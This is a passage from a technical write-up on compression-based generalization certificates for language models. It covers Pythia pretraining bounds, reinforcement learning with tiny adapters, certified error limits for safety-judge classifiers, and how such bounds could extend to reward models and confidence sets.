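Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, improved the formula by proving a bound whose leading term is proportional to the number of bits per token rather than to its square root, which is much larger when the number is small. The square root still appears in smaller terms, one of which shrinks when the loss varies little from token to token. They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because its weights did not round properly. They estimate that in a typical case the bound exceeds the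 training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss itself is about 2 nats, and the loss from random guessing is about 11.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the models had learned by adding up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss. This total grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If that continues, larger models contain fewer bits per parameter, and a parameter count increasingly overstates their complexity. The estimate comes from the training curve, though, and they say it does not explain why the complexity is low.

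### Certificates for reinforcement learning

A few hundred thousand comparisons are too few to give a useful bound at 2 bits per weight. Zhu and colleagues worked with datasets closer to this size, and counted only the bits needed to describe the change from a pretrained model. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The four tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries.

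Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student with TinyLoRA, a much smaller adapter, to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student generated. At each of 249 places in the network, TinyLoRA changes the weight matrix only along 16 fixed directions, which anyone can reconstruct from the base model and a random seed. Training sets how far to move along each direction, so the adapter consists of 3,984 numbers. They rounded these numbers to five levels and compressed the result.

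The bound does not depend on the teacher's size, because the theorem counts only the size of the final model, regardless of how it was trained. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average, and ordinary LoRA adapters on the same base model gave vacuous bounds.

A model that samples its answers may get the same prompt right once and wrong the next time, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as a separate input. Once these are fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the randomness in both the prompts and the sampling. They estimated accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts. A reward model gives the same score every time, so it would not need this step.

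The table gives the description lengths and the gaps between measured and certified accuracy that follow from their formula, at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Adapter description | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

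About 2.2 points of each gap come from measuring accuracy on a sample of the prompts. The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, which is enough to show that training improved the model on new prompts from the same source. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. With 170,000 examples instead, descriptions of these lengths would give penalties of about 8 to 13 points.

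### Certificates for safety judges

Of these results, the closest to reward modelling is in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). A safety judge is a language model that labels a prompt, an answer or both as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing judges, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, to four datasets with different definitions of "unsafe". They computed each certificate from the same examples they used for training.

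The smallest adapter is a version of TinyLoRA called LoRA-GT. In its simplest form, it has one trained number per layer, shared by all the weight matrices in that layer. For the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B, rounding each number to 2 bits gives 64 bits, and a single 16-bit scale for the whole network brings the total to 80. Storing a separate scale for each layer, as earlier versions did, would take 576 bits, 512 of them for the scales. The certificate also counts a few bits for the random seed, the choice of settings and a flag for whether the file is compressed.

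The table gives the measured test error and then the certified upper limit, both in per cent. Each entry uses the LoRA-GT adapter with the best certificate, so some adapters are larger than the simplest form.

| Judge | Egida (792 examples) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8 / 36.7 | 15.8 / 25.8 | 17.7 / 18.6 | 16.8 / 17.4 |
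| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4 / 39.5 | 20.2 / 30.5 | 28.2 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 22.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3 / 36.1 | 14.9 / 29.8 | 13.9 / 22.7 | 16.5 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3 / 38.2 | 13.4 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 18.2 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 26.5 | 15.1 / 17.8 | 16.2 / 16.9 |

On BeaverTails, the only dataset larger than the reference case's, the limits are within 2 points of the measured errors. Even 792 examples give a non-vacuous limit, but Egida has only 196 test examples, so the measured errors in that column are uncertain by up to 10 points. Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For Qwen3Guard 0.6B on BeaverTails, the score was 0.122 on test data, with a certified limit of 0.129.

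Ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous certificate in every case. On BeaverTails its adapters took 0.8 to 28 million bits, at least 2.7 bits per example. They were also 2.1 to 6.7 points more accurate there than the small adapters, because the small adapters are less flexible. The gap was larger on Aegis, where Llama Guard 3 1B had an error of 28.2% with LoRA-GT and 11.8% with LoRA.

Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the adaptation matters more for the certificate than the size of the base model. In 39 of 40 combinations of judge, dataset and loss, ranking the adapter types by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate. On BeaverTails, the certified limits for the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen judges differ by only half a point. This is partly because the formula adds no penalty for the base model. The experiments also show that very small adapters can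 work at each of these sizes, at least when the base model is already a capable safety judge.

The shortest description does not always give the best certificate. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average certificates on the two small datasets, but 4 bits did better on the two large ones, where extra bits loosen the bound only slightly and rounding errors matter more.

### From safety labels to preferences

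The theorem that Lamb and colleagues use applies to preferences almost unchanged. It requires independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. An example can be a prompt with two answers, and the loss can be 1 when the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. Annotators may disagree, because the theorem allows any joint distribution of examples and labels. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood loss with r_max = 5 has a range of 5, so the simple bound becomes five times as large.

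With 170,000 comparisons, an 80-bit adapter would have a penalty of about 1.3 percentage points, or well under 2 with the extra bits included. That penalty is about the same as the margin from testing on 8,500 held-out pairs.

It is less clear whether such a small change could teach a model a new set of preferences. The safety judges could already recognise unsafe text, and they output their verdicts as ordinary words. A plain language model would also need a linear head, which alone brings the bound to 0.37 at 16 bits per weight. With one-bit weights, the head would take 4,096 bits and the bound would be about 0.09, provided that such a crude head could still rank answers well. It would be more promising to start with an existing reward model trained on other data and use an adapter to adjust it to a new group of annotators.

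Developers would also need a reason to prefer a certificate to a held-out test. Lamb and colleagues compared the two by setting aside different shares of the training data. The held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the examples on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds were always within 3 points of each other. Certificates are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. With 170,000 comparisons, developers can easily spare enough for a held-out test, which works for any model, compressed or not.

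### What the certificates leave out

The guarantee applies only to the compressed model. If developers certify an 80-bit adapter but deploy the full LoRA version because it is more accurate, the guarantee does not cover the deployed model.

The base model must also be independent of the certification data. If it had memorised the labels of all 170,000 comparisons during pretraining, it would make no training errors and need no adapter, so the formula would give a very low error bound even if the model were useless on new pairs. The base model may have learned about the subject in pretraining, but not from these particular examples. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were in the judges' training data. Public datasets do carry this risk. The general-knowledge data used by Zhu and colleagues, for example, includes ARC and MMLU, two well-known test collections that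 had been public for years before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026.

As with a held-out test, developers need to recompute a certificate if the chatbot, its system prompt or the source of prompts changes.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised a deeper objection, asking whether uniform convergence can explain why trained networks generalise at all. They considered only the networks that training actually reaches, all of which had low true error, rather than everything the architecture could compute. In their examples, each trained network got almost everything wrong on some other dataset that was as likely to occur as its own training set. A bound that covers all these networks on nearly every dataset must therefore allow a gap of almost 1 between error on the dataset and true error.

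The description-length bound can limit the gap in both directions while becoming only slightly looser, so it must be vacuous for the networks in those examples. The certificates above are still valid, because the models with very short descriptions form a much smaller class, on which uniform convergence does hold. But the examples suggest that a certificate for a compressed model may not explain much about why the original model works.

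### Can a short description give a confidence set?

These certificates, like a held-out test, do not provide the confidence set that pessimistic planning needs, but we can adapt the coding argument to likelihoods.

Take any fixed reward model h, and divide the probability it gives to all the recorded choices by the probability under the true reward. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 2^C/δ with probability at most δ·2^(−C). Adding these probabilities over all models, as before, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h with a C-bit description satisfies

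log-likelihood of h − log-likelihood of the true reward ≤ C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

The true reward is therefore among the functions whose log-likelihood is no more than C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) below that of h. For an 80-bit adapter and δ = 0.05, this allowed gap is about 58, compared with 89 billion from counting stored models. The confidence set excludes the indifferent reward model if the adapter's log-likelihood is higher by more than 0.0004 per comparison.

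The set can be large even when the slack is small. If the candidates are all the functions that an 8-billion-parameter network can compute, many of them probably fit the recorded choices perfectly but give arbitrary scores to other answers, so the planner would again stay with the reference policy.

Restricting the candidates to models with short descriptions removes this problem. With 80-bit candidates, κ = 150 and the other constants set to 1, Zhan and colleagues' bound on lost reward is about 2.8, below the maximum of 5. The bound stays below 5 up to about 270 bits, so adapters like Zhu and colleagues', which have thousands of bits, are too large. The theorem also requires the true reward to be one of the candidates, which is even less plausible when each candidate has only 270 bits.
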